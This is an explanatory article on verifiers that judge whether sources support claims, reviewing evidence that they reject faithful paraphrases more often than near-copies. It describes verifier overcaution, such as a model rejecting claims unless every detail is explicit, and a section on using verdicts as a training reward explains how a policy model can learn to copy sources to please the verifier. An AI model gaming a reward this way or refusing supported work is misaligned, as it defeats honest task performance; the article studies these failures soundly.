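# When source-support verifiers reject faithful paraphrase

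## What a source-support verifier decides and how it can wrong a paraphrase

A source-support verifier is a model that decides whether a passage of text supports a claim. Developers use verifiers to check summaries, cited answers and other writing that a language model is supposed to base on documents, because language models still add things the documents do not contain. There is too much of this writing for people to compare every sentence with its source.

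A verifier can pass a claim that the source does not support, which is the failure most people worry about, or reject a claim that the source fully supports, which is a false negative. Verifiers tend to produce more false negatives on faithful paraphrases, which are fully supported claims worded differently from the source. An occasional false negative does little harm if a person reads the flag and overrules it. False negatives do more harm when developers train a language model to satisfy the verifier, because the model can easily avoid rejections by copying the source.

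### What counts as support

The claim is usually one sentence of a model's answer, and the source is the document or passage that the answer relies on. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a standard of support that much later work follows, called "attributable to identified sources". A claim meets the standard if an ordinary reader would affirm it with "according to the source" put in front. The whole claim has to pass, so one unsupported detail is enough to fail it.

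The reader first works out what the claim means in its context. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, "He was 25 years old" comes from a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album. It means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source has to support that fuller statement. The source is a short biography that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, but not his age at the time. The claim still counts as supported, so the standard does not require the source to use the same words.

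It is strict about meaning, though. Annotators who apply it must mark a claim as not fully supported if the wording misleads, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. In one of their training examples, the source dates the opening of the New York subway to 1904, and the response fails because it says "late 1904". The verdict does not depend on whether the source is trustworthy or the claim is true. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) spells out the same convention for LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for verifiers, which gathers human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. Even a true claim is unsupported if the document does not entail it.

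### How a verifier reaches its verdict

Many earlier verifiers are classifiers for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) trained a large model on NLI examples, gave it the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and used the probability of entailment as the support score.

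Other developers train small models specifically to check support. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used GPT-4 to create training examples with realistic factual errors and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy on the task at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

A developer can also prompt a general language model to act as judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a full prompt that instructs the model to accept stylistic paraphrasing, because only factual content matters, but also to be conservative and label a sentence unfaithful "when in doubt". These instructions conflict whenever the doubt comes from unfamiliar wording.

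In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which are general-purpose like a prompted judge but return a probability instead of text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026.

When a verifier returns a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which a claim counts as supported. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, use the benchmark's conventional threshold of 0.5. Suppose a near-copy of the source scores 0.9 and a faithful paraphrase scores 0.4. At 0.5, only the near-copy passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would let the paraphrase pass, along with every false claim that scores between 0.3 and 0.5. If a false claim scores 0.8, no threshold can accept the paraphrase and reject that claim.

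Some prompted judges have no threshold to adjust. For example, do Rosario and Atef used GPT-6 Astra as a judge and found that its provider exposes no token probabilities, so the user gets only a label, and the strictness depends on the model and the prompt. Strictness greatly affects how much a verifier labels unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares verifiers on the same set of outputs. A lenient verifier calls about 3% unsupported and a strict NLI judge calls roughly 14–18% unsupported, and much of the difference is false rejection.

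### A worked example

The three claims below are about an invented source sentence: "The firm sacked half of its employees after profits fell for three years in a row."

- Near-copy: "The firm sacked half of its employees after profits fell."
- Faithful paraphrase: "The company dismissed one in two of its staff following a third consecutive annual drop in profits."
- Distortion: "The firm sacked half of its employees before profits fell for three years in a row."

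The source supports the near-copy and the paraphrase. It contradicts the distortion, which changes one word so that the sackings come before the fall in profits.

Researchers measure lexical overlap, the wording a claim shares with its source, in several ways. The word-overlap ratio is the fraction of the claim's words that occur anywhere in the source. ROUGE-2 precision, which Godbole and Jia use, is the fraction of the claim's two-word sequences that occur in the source. Seven of the paraphrase's 17 words occur in the source, and six of those are grammatical filler such as "of" and "the". Only one of its 16 two-word sequences, "of its", occurs there. The distortion has only one word that is not in the source, and only the two sequences containing that word are missing from the source.

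| Claim | Word-overlap ratio | ROUGE-2 precision | Correct verdict | Verdict of a verifier that goes by wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 10/10 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | Supported | Supported |
| Faithful paraphrase | 7/17 = 0.41 | 1/16 = 0.06 | Supported | Unsupported (false negative) |
| Distortion | 15/16 = 0.94 | 13/15 = 0.87 | Unsupported | Supported (false positive) |

The verifier in the last column is exaggerated, since real verifiers also respond to meaning. But it shows how relying on wording causes both errors, making a verifier too strict with the paraphrase and too lenient with the distortion.

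Other measures use longer runs of text. Copy share is the fraction of words inside verbatim matches of at least a set length. With a three-word minimum, it is 1.00 for the near-copy, 0.94 for the distortion and zero for the paraphrase. Extractive coverage and density come from research on news summaries, and both start by finding the longest fragments of the claim that also appear in the source. Coverage is the fraction of the claim's words in these fragments. A fragment can be a single word, so coverage equals the word-overlap ratio. Density is the average, over all words in the claim, of the length of the fragment each word belongs to, with zero for words outside any fragment. It is 10 for the near-copy, about 7.1 for the distortion (which has runs of seven and eight words) and about 0.5 for the paraphrase.

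All these measures give the distortion a score close to the near-copy's. In real text, distortions that keep most of the source's wording are less common than the example might suggest, because copied sentences contain fewer mistakes than reworded ones. A verifier that accepts copied sentences more often may therefore simply be judging them correctly. The bias shows only if the verifier rejects reworded claims more often than copied ones among claims that people have already judged to be supported.

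### Error rates, and what balanced accuracy hides

The true positive rate is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of the 11 datasets and averages the results. Accuracy is balanced because some of the datasets consist mostly of supported claims, and a verifier that accepted every claim would get a high raw accuracy on them.

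Two verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy but reject very different numbers of supported claims. On a test with 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, verifier A might accept 95 of the supported claims and reject 65 of the unsupported ones, while verifier B accepts 65 and rejects 95. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%, but A rejects five supported claims and B rejects 35. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a checker built from several models, found a smaller difference between two of those models. Their balanced accuracies were 78.7% and 79.6%, but the first accepted 89.5% of supported claims and the second 79.7%.

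Even the true positive rate is an average over claims of every wording. Suppose half of the 100 supported claims are near-copies and half are paraphrases. Verifier B's 65 acceptances could be 33 near-copies and 32 paraphrases, which would mean it rejects both kinds at about the same rate. They could also be 49 near-copies and 16 paraphrases, which would mean it penalizes rewording heavily. We can only distinguish these cases by breaking down the supported claims by their overlap with the source.

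According to do Rosario and Atef, wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly refusing one, because a refused claim leads to a retry or a hedge, while an accepted one reaches the user marked as verified. This seems right for a filter between a model and its users, and it gives developers a reason to tolerate a low true positive rate. It is much less clear that the reasoning applies to training.

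### Where faithful paraphrase ends

Verifiers are right to reject many rewordings. "The firm sacked half of its employees because profits fell" strengthens the source sentence by adding a cause. "The firm sacked half of its engineers" narrows it, and "Firms sack employees after profits fall" turns it into a generalization. Leaving something out is usually harmless. Honovich and colleagues point out that part of a source can be consistent with the whole without being a paraphrase of it, which is why the near-copy above passes even though it omits the three years.

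The boundary is not always so clear. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that explains its verdicts. They report a case where the source says a regulation aimed at "lowering greenhouse gas output" and the claim says the policy was meant "to reduce emissions". The human label was "attributable", but the verifier rejected the claim, and its explanation was that "emissions" is the broader term. Yuan and colleagues count this as a false positive because their positive class is "Not Attributable"; if the positive class were "attributable", it would be a false negative. Most readers would agree with the label, but the objection is not absurd, since soot is an emission too, and an annotator who had just rejected "late 1904" might hesitate.

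Disputes of this kind are a reason not to take any count of false negatives too literally. Honovich and colleagues looked at 80 examples where their three best methods all disagreed with the human label, and judged the label wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 examples, they found only 10 wrong labels. Most labels therefore seem sound, but errors are more common where verifiers and annotators disagree.

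A verifier may also reject a claim because the evidence never reached it. Some verifiers can process only a few hundred words at once, so developers split the document into chunks, score the claim against each and keep the best result. If the claim combines a fact from the first page with one from the last, it may not be supported by any single chunk. When Godbole and Jia imposed 500-token chunks on a verifier that can process much longer documents, it labeled claims attributable 6% less often on average for documents of more than 500 words. A claim that draws on distant passages is likely to be reworded, so this fault can look like a bias against paraphrase in the results, although it needs a different fix.

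### Verdicts as a training reward

Developers can also use a verifier to train the model whose writing it checks. This model, called the policy, answers a question and cites passages for what it writes. The verifier compares each sentence with its cited passage, and the share of sentences it accepts becomes the answer's score, called the faithfulness reward. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the verifier rejects one sentence in a four-sentence answer, the score is 0.75, whether that sentence was an invention or a faithful paraphrase. If the policy replaces a rejected paraphrase with the source's own words on another attempt, and the verifier accepts them, the score rises to 1. Over many thousands of answers, the policy can learn to copy even where its paraphrases were correct. The pressure to copy grows with the difference between the verifier's acceptance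 rates for copied and reworded sentences.

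## Human-labelled claims sorted by shared wording

Researchers have sorted human-labelled claims by how much wording they share with the source, and counted how many of the supported ones a verifier accepts at each level of overlap. The verifier's true positive rate falls as overlap falls. It would stay about the same if the verifier judged only meaning and the claims were otherwise alike. But reworded claims differ from copied ones in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much of the fall comes from the wording itself.

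### Entailment models

The pattern appeared early in NLI models, the basis of many earlier verifiers. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two then-standard language models, on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. They tested the models on SNLI, a separate collection written by crowd workers. They counted a hypothesis as "not entailed" if the premise either contradicted it or left it open, and sorted the pairs into seven bins by word-overlap ratio. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

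| Word-overlap ratio | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full) | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0 to under 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
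| 0 (none) | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

BERT accepts nearly every entailed pair at full word overlap, but little more than half of them when overlap is below 0.2, where RoBERTa accepts about two thirds. Rajaee and colleagues call this tendency to label pairs "not entailed" when they share few words the reverse word-overlap bias. The better-known bias, accepting whatever repeats the premise's words, is severe only at full overlap, whereas the reverse bias grows as overlap falls over most of the range. The invented paraphrase about the sacked employees has an overlap ratio of 0.41. BERT rejects about one in four entailed pairs in that bin, and RoBERTa about one in seven.

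One entailed pair at the low end has the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and the hypothesis "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game." The only word they share is "a", which gives a ratio of 1/14. Most of the hypothesis rewords the premise, though a reader also has to know that poker is a card game.

High accuracy on non-entailed pairs at low overlap is weak evidence of bias, because a hypothesis that shares few words with its premise is often about something else. In one example, the premise is that a woman is sitting in a flowering tree, and the hypothesis is that she is making breakfast for her husband. Such pairs are easy to reject on meaning alone, so the stronger evidence of bias is in the entailed columns. Acceptance of entailed pairs rises again slightly at zero overlap, perhaps because some hypotheses there are short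 and general, such as "People are outside" for a couple sitting in the grass.

Rajaee and colleagues warn that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in minority groups, and entailed pairs with little overlap are one such group. Some of the rejections counted as errors may therefore be correct. But it would take a great many bad labels to produce a fall from 99.7% to 55.5%, and the fall is gradual across six bins. Both models are small and old, so the result is mostly of historical interest and is limited evidence about today's verifiers.

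### Verifiers on LLM-AggreFact

Godbole and Jia ran the same kind of test on five models that developers use as verifiers. Two were prompted judges, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three came from the MiniCheck series. The claims came from the validation set of LLM-AggreFact, whose datasets they divided into five groups by task: summaries, sentences from language models' responses, sentences from Wikipedia, long answers to questions, and text written from structured data. Within each group they sorted the claims by ROUGE-2 precision into five bins, so "low overlap" means low for that kind of writing. They then computed each verifier's true positive and true negative rates in every bin.

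All five verifiers accept fewer supported claims when wording overlap with the source is low, and more unsupported claims when it is high. The second trend is especially strong for summaries and long answers, where the verifiers catch only about half of the unsupported claims that closely follow the source's wording. Both trends are what one would expect if the verifiers rely partly on wording.

Averaged over the datasets, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejects 12% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 34% of unsupported ones. Only the smallest MiniCheck model, which is based on RoBERTa, has a higher rate of wrong rejections (29%) than of wrong acceptances (24%).

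Comparing two of the summary datasets gives a sense of the effect's size. AggreFact-CNN contains summaries of news articles by systems that tend to copy, while AggreFact-XSum contains one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily. Hobbs and Hinson report error rates on the same datasets for two newer commercial decision models and for GauntletScore, their company's checker, which combines those two models with a general-purpose frontier model. The table's first five rows use Godbole and Jia's validation claims and the last three use Hobbs and Hinson's test claims, so small differences between the two sets of rows mean little.

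| Verifier | Supported claims rejected, CNN (%) | Supported claims rejected, XSum (%) | Unsupported claims accepted, CNN (%) | Unsupported claims accepted, XSum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.2 | 27.7 | 71.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.0 | 32.2 | 59.3 | 25.8 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 6.0 | 28.4 | 69.5 | 25.3 |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5 | 10.0 | 26.6 | 59.3 | 36.6 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 14.8 | 40.4 | 66.1 | 26.4 |
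| Decision model A | 2.6 | 23.5 | 63.2 | 24.9 |
| Decision model B | 1.8 | 15.1 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| GauntletScore | 5.0 | 35.1 | 42.1 | 15.0 |

Every verifier rejects a larger share of supported claims on XSum than on CNN, by 13 to 30 percentage points, and accepts a larger share of unsupported claims on CNN than on XSum. The decision models, which date from 2026 and are newer than the verifiers Godbole and Jia tested, still show this difference, although it is smaller for decision model B than for any of the older verifiers.

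The two datasets also differ in claim length. A claim in AggreFact-CNN is a whole summary of about three sentences, while a claim in AggreFact-XSum is a single sentence. This might help to explain why verifiers miss so many errors on CNN, where one wrong detail can be overlooked among several correct ones. It does not obviously explain why they reject so few of CNN's supported claims, since a longer claim contains more details that a verifier could wrongly reject. The difference also suggests a weakness in the binned analysis. Godbole and Jia put both datasets in the summary group, so XSum probably supplies many of the claims in that group's lowest bins and CNN many of those in its highest. Part of the trend within the group could therefore be due to differences between the datasets.

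Godbole and Jia also caution that their analysis assumes accurate labels with little ambiguity. Annotators make mistakes, and they sometimes have information that the verifier lacks. Even mistakes unrelated to wording can produce a trend. If annotators wrongly labelled 5% of unsupported claims as supported, these mistakes would make up about half a percent of the claims labelled "supported" in AggreFact-CNN, where about nine claims in ten are supported, but about 5% in AggreFact-XSum, which is split almost evenly. A perfect verifier would reject all the mislabelled claims, so it would appear to wrongly reject a larger share of supported claims in XSum.

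A 5% mistake rate is still too low to explain the table. Annotator mistakes alone would produce a 20-point gap only if annotators marked about a quarter of XSum's unsupported claims as supported. That rate is possible for ambiguous material but seems high in general. In Honovich and colleagues' random sample, only 10 labels in 100 were wrong, counting mistakes in both directions.

### Recall on supported claims in newer tests

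The true positive rate, or recall, varies widely among verifiers. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* compares five of them on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90 | 54 |
| OpenScholar's judge | 50 | 92 |
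| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 |
| RAGAS | 30 | 96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25 | 97 |

On this test, GPT-4o rejects more than half of the supported claims, and the NLI model rejects three quarters. A developer who used either model's verdicts to reward a policy would penalize a lot of accurate writing.

These numbers do not show that wording is to blame. AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI also return scores, and the paper compares how well those scores rank claims. The probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one is 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI and 0.87 for GPT-4o. The three rank claims about equally well, so their very different recall comes mostly from the score each requires to count a claim as supported.

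It is also unclear how far SciFact's claims depart from the wording of their sources. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.087 between SciFact claims and their evidence, measured by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. An abstract is much longer than a one-sentence claim, so the score would be low even if the claim were a verbatim quotation. We can't compare 0.087 with the bins that Rajaee and colleagues used.

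SciFact also provides some evidence that verifiers respond to more than vocabulary. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness* reports that claims share about as much wording with passages that refute them as with passages that support them (Jaccard similarities of 0.055 and 0.064, respectively), but AttrScore-3B gives the supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and the refuting ones 0.50. A verifier that only counted shared words would give both groups similar scores.

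Hobbs and Hinson examined false negatives on WiCE, a dataset that checks Wikipedia sentences against the web pages they cite. GauntletScore accepts 71% of the supported claims in WiCE, while decision model A alone accepts 88%. In a sample of 30 of GauntletScore's errors, most of the false negatives occurred because the system was too strict. It rejected a fair paraphrase or did not confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. In 9 of the 16 wrongly rejected claims, both decision models had given the right answer on their own, so the rejection came from the extra checks that GauntletScore adds. AI agents analysed the sample and no person checked their work, so this evidence is weaker than the error rates, but few others have studied what the rejected claims have in common.

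Verifiers also reject many supported claims in datasets that nobody describes as heavily paraphrased. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to specialists' questions, decision model B accepts only 63% of the supported claims, compared with 85% on XSum. It also accepts 43% of ExpertQA's unsupported claims, so the dataset seems hard for it in general.

Current language models can do much better on some material. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested several of them on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court, and the strongest reached an accuracy of 0.97. An accuracy that high means few false negatives, at least on brief statements of this sort. Demir and Canbaz emphasize the opposite error, in which models mark unsupported claims as supported even when they have the full text of the opinion. It is uncertain whether the same models would do as well on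 the long, freely worded answers that a policy usually writes in training.

### Copied sentences really do contain fewer errors

New writing usually has no human labels to check a verifier's scores against, so a low acceptance rate can mean either that the verifier is wrong or that the sentences are. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed figures on this kind of writing in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They took four open models from the Qwen3.5 and Llama 3 families, before training them on any verifier's verdicts, and sampled eight answers to each question in four question collections. The models were given retrieved passages to work from. Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if its copy share, counting matches of five or more words, is at least one half, and authored otherwise.

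Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the verifier they later use as the reward, rejects authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones across all models and collections. On ELI5, where people ask for explanations in simple terms, it rejects 23.9% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 3.0% of those it copied. On ClapNQ the rates are 3.6% and 1.1%. Two other verifiers also reject authored sentences more often, MiniCheck-Flan-T5 in all 16 combinations of model and collection and AlignScore in 15.

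The definition of "copied" has an arbitrary cutoff, so Pham and colleagues also looked for the effect among authored sentences alone. They took 21,970, leaving out vacuous ones that the question alone would support, and used ROUGE-L to measure how similar each was to the closest sentence in the passages. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, even with other words in between. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. For MiniCheck-Flan-T5 the figures are 73.3%, 82.9% and 89.2%. The cutoff therefore did not create the preference for copying. But these sentences have no human labels, and the least similar third may well contain more real mistakes.

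There is good reason to expect more errors in text that shares less wording with its source. A model that invents a detail has to use words for it, and those words are often missing from the source. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) starts from the same hypothesis and measures how many of a claim's noun phrases appear in the video it cites. Pham and colleagues tested the idea on RAGTruth, whose annotators marked the unsupported parts of language models' responses without using a verifier. Across the dataset's 131,087 sentences, 12.2% of authored sentences contain an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. When the sentences are divided into tenths by copy share, the error rate falls steadily from 13.7% in the lowest tenth to 0.6% in the highest.

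A verifier with no bias against rewording would therefore still accept copied sentences more often. Its acceptance rate for either kind of sentence is

acceptance rate = (share supported × true positive rate) + (share unsupported × (1 − true negative rate))

Suppose a verifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 80% for both copied and authored sentences. If 2% of the copied sentences are unsupported, it accepts 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 93.5% of them. If 12% of the authored sentences are unsupported, it accepts 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 86.0%. The difference between these acceptance rates, the support gap, is 7.5 points, and it arises entirely because a larger share of the authored sentences is unsupported. On the questions that Pham and colleagues set aside for training, the gap in the models' own samples ranges from 7.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 12.3 points for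 Llama-3.2-3B. A gap at the lower end of that range could therefore arise without any verifier bias.

Subtracting the human error rates from the verifier's rejection rates would not measure the verifier's bias, because the two sets of figures describe different writing. The human labels are for responses by older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and they cover summaries and descriptions of businesses as well as answers. The verifier's rejections are for new answers by Qwen3.5 and Llama 3 models, which may make fewer mistakes or different ones. On RAGTruth, the human error rates for authored and copied sentences differ by 10.3 points, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rejection rates differ by only 3.8 to 10.1 points when the four models answer RAGTruth's questions. The subtraction would therefore give a negative number for every model, wrongly suggesting that the verifier favors authored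 sentences.

Subtraction can fail even on a single set of sentences, because a verifier's two kinds of error can cancel out. If 100 of 1,000 authored sentences are unsupported, a verifier that misses 40 of them and wrongly rejects 40 supported sentences will still reject exactly 100. Its rejection rate matches the human error rate, but 40 faithful sentences lose credit. Identifying those 40 requires human labels for the same sentences. Godbole and Jia's test has such labels, so it is better evidence of bias than Pham and colleagues' larger samples, even though its verifiers and claims are older.

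### Low overlap often comes with more inference

With human labels, we can exclude unsupported claims from the comparison, but the supported claims that remain may differ in difficulty. A verifier only has to find a copied sentence in the source. If a claim draws a conclusion, combines two facts or converts a quantity, it will usually need new words, and the verifier must also follow a step of reasoning. When the verifier rejects such a claim, the overlap score does not show whether the wording or the reasoning caused the rejection. Claims that combine distant parts of a document raise a similar problem for verifiers that read it in chunks.

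Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, give an example in which the document says that the temperature at which water boils is 212F, and a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters rejects the claim "Water boils at 100C". Three of the claim's four words occur in the document, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to be the problem. The verifier would have to convert the temperature. However, only one of the claim's three two-word sequences occurs in the document, so a study that sorts claims by ROUGE-2 precision could easily count this as a rejected paraphrase.

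Rao and Callison-Burch also trained their own 1-billion-parameter verifier and categorized its mistakes. On SciFact, 41.4% of them come from overcaution, meaning that the verifier rejects a claim unless the document states every component explicitly. In one case it rejected a claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not mention that number of genomes. Strict rules can have a similar effect in a larger system. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that must withhold any verdict it cannot tie to evidence. These rules do no harm on claims about Wikipedia facts, but on real-world claims they lose more correct verdicts than they gain, because the human verdict there often rests on an inference from the evidence.

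Even finding the supporting passage gets harder when its wording differs from the answer's. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness* tested whether rankers could pick the passage that a human had marked as supporting an answer to a question about a research paper. A word-matching search method and a Gemma 4 language model both succeeded 88% of the time on the half of the answers that shared more vocabulary with the passage. On the quarter with the least overlap, the search method fell to 31% and the language model, which can read for meaning, fell to 53%. The test does not show whether the language model did worse because the words differed or because those answers required harder reasoning.

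Inference may not explain all the rejections on LLM-AggreFact. Rao and Callison-Burch had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for the benchmark's claims and found that checking most claims takes little more than finding a matching passage. They kept only the cases where its verdict agreed with the human label, about four fifths of the total, so they probably lost many of the hard ones. But they also found that roughly half of the cases in AggreFact-CNN require combining information from several places. Verifiers rarely reject CNN's supported claims, so this requirement does not seem to cause many rejections when the wording is close to the source. This suggests that wording is part of the cause, though the comparison between datasets is indirect. A more direct test would be to reword a supported claim without changing its meaning and check whether the verdict changes.

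## Tests that reword the claim and keep its meaning

A rewording test compares two wordings of the same claim, whereas sorting claims by overlap compares different claims. If a verifier accepts a claim and rejects a rewording with exactly the same meaning, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The difficulty of the fact and the length of the reasoning can't explain the change, because they are the same for both wordings. However, someone has to check that the meaning stayed the same, and this gets harder as the new wording moves away from the old.

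### PAWS and wrongful acceptance

*PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling; Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), the best-known collection of reworded pairs, tests almost the opposite problem. Its 108,463 sentence pairs share nearly all their words, but only some have the same meaning. Earlier collections did little to test whether models use word order. Of the 400,000 question pairs in Quora Question Pairs, for example, only about 1,000 use exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model can do well by treating the same words as the same meaning.

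Most non-paraphrases in PAWS come from word swapping. A program labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organization. It then swaps words that have the same label, and uses a language model to find the most natural result. The program discards the new sentence if it is much less probable than the original. Human raters judged 88% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia to be non-paraphrases.

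To get more true paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues translated sentences into German and back and kept the results whose vocabulary stayed close to the original's. Raters judged 95% of these to be paraphrases. Five people rated each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

- Not a paraphrase (word swapping): "Jerry looks over Tom's shoulder and gets punched" and "Tom looks over Jerry's shoulder and gets punched".
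- Paraphrase (back-translation): "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia".

The models of the time did very badly. A BERT model trained on Quora Question Pairs scored 90.5% on other Quora pairs but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of these are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have scored about the same. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training raised its PAWS score to 85.0% without lowering its score on the ordinary Quora pairs. The same addition raised the score of a much simpler model, which mostly compares the words two sentences contain, only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

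The verifier benchmark *TRUE* includes 8,000 of the Wikipedia pairs, with one sentence as the source and the other as the claim. It labels paraphrases "consistent with the source" and non-paraphrases "inconsistent". This conversion isn't exact, because a claim that leaves out part of the source can be supported without being a paraphrase. It works well enough here because the non-paraphrases in PAWS usually contradict the source.

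The three verifiers that did best on the benchmark as a whole score a randomly chosen consistent pair from PAWS above a randomly chosen inconsistent one 86% to 90% of the time. Counting shared words does so only 51% of the time, which is about chance. But ROUGE-L, which also takes account of word order, does so 82% of the time, even though it doesn't measure meaning. A verifier could therefore score nearly as well on PAWS by detecting only how much the word order has changed.

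More importantly, PAWS has almost no distant paraphrases. *TRUE* reports an average word overlap between source and claim of 0.938 for the paraphrases and 0.934 for the non-paraphrases, where 1 means the two sentences use the same words. The invented paraphrase about the sacked employees shared only 41% of its words with its source. A verifier that handled word order perfectly but rejected any claim with less than 80% of its words in the source would do very well on PAWS and still reject every distant paraphrase. A good score on PAWS is therefore evidence that a verifier does not accept scrambled falsehoods, but very little evidence that it accepts faithful paraphrase.

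### Paraphrases that share few words

The missing counterpart is a collection of pairs with the same meaning and few words in common. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, tried to build one by paying crowd workers to rewrite sentences as differently as possible. The payment in dollars for each rewrite was

payment = m / (1 + e^(5b))²

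Here m is 1 if an NLI model finds that each sentence entails the other, and 0 otherwise. The variable b is the pair's BLEURT score, a trained model's rating of how similar the two sentences are, usually between −2.2 and 1.1. When m is 1, a rewrite earns 25 cents at a BLEURT score of 0, about 99 cents at −1 and less than a cent at 0.5. Workers could see what a sentence would earn and revise it before submitting it.

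Only 53% of 5,007 attempts both kept the meaning, according to the NLI model, and differed enough to count. One successful attempt changed "So, can we please get out of here?" to "So is it okay if we please go?" Nighojkar and Licato then tested a RoBERTa model trained to spot paraphrases on Twitter. The correlation between its answers and the labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was about 0.35 on an older collection of news sentences and 0.22 on the new pairs.

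These pairs may be less suitable for testing verifiers than they look, because an NLI model labelled them and NLI models are among the verifiers we want to test. If the labelling model tends to answer "not entailed" when two sentences share few words, as Rajaee and colleagues found for BERT and RoBERTa, it would label many faithful rewrites as non-paraphrases, and a better verifier that accepted them would be marked wrong. The labelling model does make mistakes, such as treating "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!".

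BLEURT is not a reliable measure of shared wording either. One worker changed "Treatment successful" to "The treatment was successful", misspelling the last word. The wording had hardly changed, but the pair scored −0.871, enough to earn about 97 cents. A better collection would measure overlap directly and take its labels from people, as PAWS does. Including several rewrites of each claim, at different distances from the source, would also show where a verifier starts to fail.

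### Harmless edits compared with real corrections

A useful way to judge a change in score is to compare it with how far the score moves when someone corrects a real error. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) make this comparison. They started with summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their sources, along with minimally corrected versions. They then had a GPT-4 model edit the uncorrected summaries in ways that should not affect their accuracy. It paraphrased them, swapped in synonyms, simplified the sentences, reduced the variety of the vocabulary, shuffled the order, added negations that cancel out, or inserted an irrelevant sentence from the source.

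They applied six scoring methods to all these versions. SummaC-Conv applies an NLI model sentence by sentence, and QuestEval generates questions from the texts and compares the answers. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to check text, and the sixth method is a prompted GPT-4 judge. A good method's score would rise after a correction and stay the same after the other edits.

| Method | After a factual correction | After harmless edits |
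|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | Clear rise | Falls with negations and moves with several other edits; an added source sentence raises it less than a correction does |
| AlignScore | Clear rise | Moves with several edits; an added source sentence raises it about as much as a correction |
| GPT-4 judge | Clear rise | Falls with negations, otherwise fairly stable; an added source sentence raises it less than a correction does |
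| UniEval | Small rise | Falls with negations; an added source sentence raises it about as much as a correction |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise | An added source sentence raises it a great deal |
| QuestEval | No change on average | An added source sentence raises it a great deal |

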